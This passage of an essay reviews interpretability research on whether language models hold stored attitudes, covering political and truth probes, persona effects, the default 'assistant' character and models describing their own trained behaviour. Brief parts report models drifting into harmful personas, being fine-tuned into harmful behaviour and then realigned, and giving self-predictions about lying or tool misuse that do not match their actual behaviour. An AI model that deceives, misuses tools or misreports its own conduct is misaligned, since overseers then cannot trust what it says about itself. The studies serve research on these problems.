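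The model with the 96 percent figure is the one Kang tested. When Armstrong had it answer as a survey respondent, a "yes" made another "yes" more likely in only 12 percent of pairs. When Armstrong changed the system prompt to describe a helpful assistant, the figure rose to 81 percent. The effect depended mainly on ten of the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Under the new prompt, the same ten heads pushed the second answer in the opposite direction. Armstrong found no such reversal in five other models given the two prompts. The reversal may partly explain why Kang's results changed so much when the prompt described a survey respondent, although Kang used different questions.

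Both versions of each conversation contain the same first question, so the shift comes from the inserted answer alone. The shift seems to have little to do with reasons. Armstrong tried to transfer it by patching a single layer, and in most models a direction computed from the other three subject areas transferred nearly all of the shift that such a patch could. An answer about foods therefore affects the next answer in much the same way as an answer about politicians. A model could have a settled view of politicians' honesty and still show this effect.

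Ablating the direction would not reveal that settled view, because it can also change answers to questions asked on their own. With the version of ablation that had the fewest side effects, 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models gave the same answer to at least 90 percent of these questions, but the other three did so for only 60 to 78 percent. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. The results come from short yes-or-no questions and inserted answers. An answer that a model writes itself, perhaps after some reasoning or on a graded scale, might be represented differently inside the model.

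### Whose politics a probe measures

Armstrong's direction explains how an answer, once it is in the text, affects later ones. Other researchers have looked for directions that correspond to opinions. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave three small open models the opening words of a statement by each of 552 US politicians, nearly all members of Congress between 2019 and 2021. They trained probes to predict each politician's position on a standard liberal–conservative scale derived from voting records. For politicians left out of the training, the best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores.

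The models could have memorized these scores, which are public. But the same probes also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets when the models wrote as those outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. The probes had apparently found a general liberal–conservative direction. Steering the models along this direction also changed what they wrote about issues such as immigration and gun control. The strength of the steering correlated with the slant of the text at 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models.

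The direction therefore affects what the models write, but, like the answers in a simulated survey, it isn't evidence of what they favor. The probes were trained on text written in other people's names, and their readings follow whichever view the text expresses. In an essay on abortion, the reading was liberal where the model wrote about a woman's right to make decisions about her own body, and conservative where it described abortion as ending a human life. A single scale may also be too crude to measure the views in a text. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix up separate concepts, and they use several dimensions instead.

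A probe can also find information that the model isn't using, as Ma and Rui's experiment with rhymes showed. Kim and colleagues found that editing the early and middle layers changed the slant of the text, while editing the later ones had almost no effect. Yet in one of their models, the most predictive attention head was in the 24th of 32 layers.

Timing also makes it hard to tell whether an attitude existed before the question. A probe applied at the end of a question reads a state that the model computed after receiving it. That state could be a stored evaluation becoming active or one the model has just constructed. The weights existed before the question, but a probe doesn't read them directly.

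### One statement, two personas

Probes for truth and morality might reflect a model's own view more closely than a probe for other people's politics. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained truth and morality probes on thousands of uncontroversial examples. For truth, these included correct and incorrect descriptions of a film, and for morality, telling a supervisor the truth and lying about being sick. They then instructed Llama 3.1 8B in one line to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied the same probes to disputed statements.

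For factual claims that liberals usually endorse, one probe gave a median probability of truth of 86 percent with no persona, 98 percent with a liberal persona, and well below 50 percent with a conservative persona. For actions that conservatives usually find acceptable, the median ratings from three kinds of probe were 3 to 21 percent with the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent with the conservative one. The probes remained highly accurate on ordinary statements under both personas, except for one truth probe, whose accuracy dropped from 97 to 88 percent.

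The persona also changed how the model represented individual words. Kozlowski and colleagues used the model's activations to place 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative scale and a good–bad scale. More liberal words tended to score as better under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), and more conservative words tended to score as better under the conservative persona (0.79). With no persona, the correlation was 0.02. Similar changes appeared in seven other models, and the changes resembled the differences between simpler language models trained separately on liberal and conservative texts.

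The word scales suggest that the model has no default politics, but even with no persona, the probes rated most liberal positions as true or acceptable, and the model tended to endorse those positions when asked. Some of these positions concerned matters such as climate change, where the model may just have been reporting the evidence. Still, a researcher using only the word scales would have missed a leaning that shows up in the model's answers.

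In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation can have the same effect as a persona. They looked in Gemma 3 27B for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They included conversations in which the user had announced that it was "opposite day", so that the direction would not just track which answer the model was likely to give.

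They then replayed conversations in which an AI discussed its own consciousness or claimed spiritual powers. Answers to basic science questions stayed on the correct side of the direction, but answers about the subject of the conversation switched sides. The model's own answers also changed. After the conversation about spiritual powers, its accuracy fell from 99 to 95 percent on general facts and from 78 percent to zero on questions about the subject of that conversation.

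Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not as a change in what the model believes. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious. The readings moved back and forth as the model took each side. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had a much smaller effect. The researchers tested only a few conversations. They also read the activations after the answer was in the text, so the readings can't show what caused the answer.

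Both studies make it harder to equate a stored attitude with a position along one fixed direction. A representationalist could reply that the model stores its beliefs in some other form, or that each character has its own beliefs. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode a trait such as assertiveness differently under different personas. Probes trained on the default assistant may therefore become less reliable under another persona, and researchers may also need to measure traits separately for each character.

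The research post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* comes closer to measuring an evaluation. The researcher trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's choices between tasks, and the probes also predicted how its preferences changed under new system prompts, including personas. This suggests that the model uses the same internal signal for preferences whichever character it is playing. Steering along the probes' directions affected the choices only weakly, so the signal may be one influence among many, or the probes may have captured it imperfectly.

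### The default character

A model answers as some character even when the prompt doesn't specify one, and that default character could be a lasting disposition. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) described *persona vectors*, directions that correspond to character traits, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied whole characters by having three open models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and also in their default role.

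The characters' activations differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant's. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, near the default, and bards and ghosts were at the other. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to adopt other identities, and some invented human life stories. When Lu and colleagues kept two of the models from moving too far in that direction, harmful responses to prompts with a harmful persona fell by nearly 60 percent, and the models' scores on ability tests did not drop.

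Part of this default seems to come from pre-training. Lu and colleagues took the direction from instruction-tuned models and used it to steer the corresponding base models. When continuing "My job is to", the steered models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose.

The model's default character is better evidence than the political probes of a disposition that exists before the conversation, because it appears without a persona in the prompt and changing it changes what the model does. But we learn little from it about how that character would judge affirmative action.

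The default is also easy to shift. Lu and colleagues simulated long conversations and found that coding and writing tasks kept the models close to it, while emotional conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved them away. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. The model's position therefore depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

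### Models that describe their own training

Researchers can be surer that a disposition is in the weights if they trained the model to have it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jan Betley and colleagues did this earlier that year. They trained models to behave in a particular way, such as choosing a gamble over a guaranteed reward, but never to describe that behavior. When asked about themselves afterward, the models described it correctly, for instance by calling themselves risk-seeking. The prompt gave no examples of their choices, so the description must have come from what training had changed in the models.

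How the description comes about is less clear. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and found that a very small change to the weights of a single layer was enough to produce it. Adding one fixed direction to the activations, without changing the weights, also worked, and Gemma 2 9B then described itself as risk-seeking every time. Such a direction might make the model favor risky options and also favor the word "risk" when it describes itself, without basing the description on its choices. A direction that made a model describe its code as insecure had almost nothing in common with the one for risk, so the models had probably not acquired a general ability to observe themselves.

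*Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment that is harder to explain this way. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as apartments, using randomly generated weights for qualities like natural light and quiet surroundings. The models could then report those weights accurately and, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), did so without seeing their own choices. A general pull toward one word would not produce the right numbers for randomly generated weights.

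A model's self-descriptions can also change with further training. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained versions of GPT-4.1 on data that made them behave harmfully, then retrained them to behave well. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first training than they did before it or after the retraining.

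In all these experiments, the researchers had just trained the models to behave in unusual ways. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, including whether they would give in to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own did.

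A model that says it would admit a mistake may be giving a fair description of AI assistants in general. The description may also be true of that model, but asking a different model would be almost as informative. Blandfort and Pawar tried to improve models' self-predictions by training each model on records of its own behavior. The models became better at some narrow predictions, but the training also changed the behavior they were predicting.
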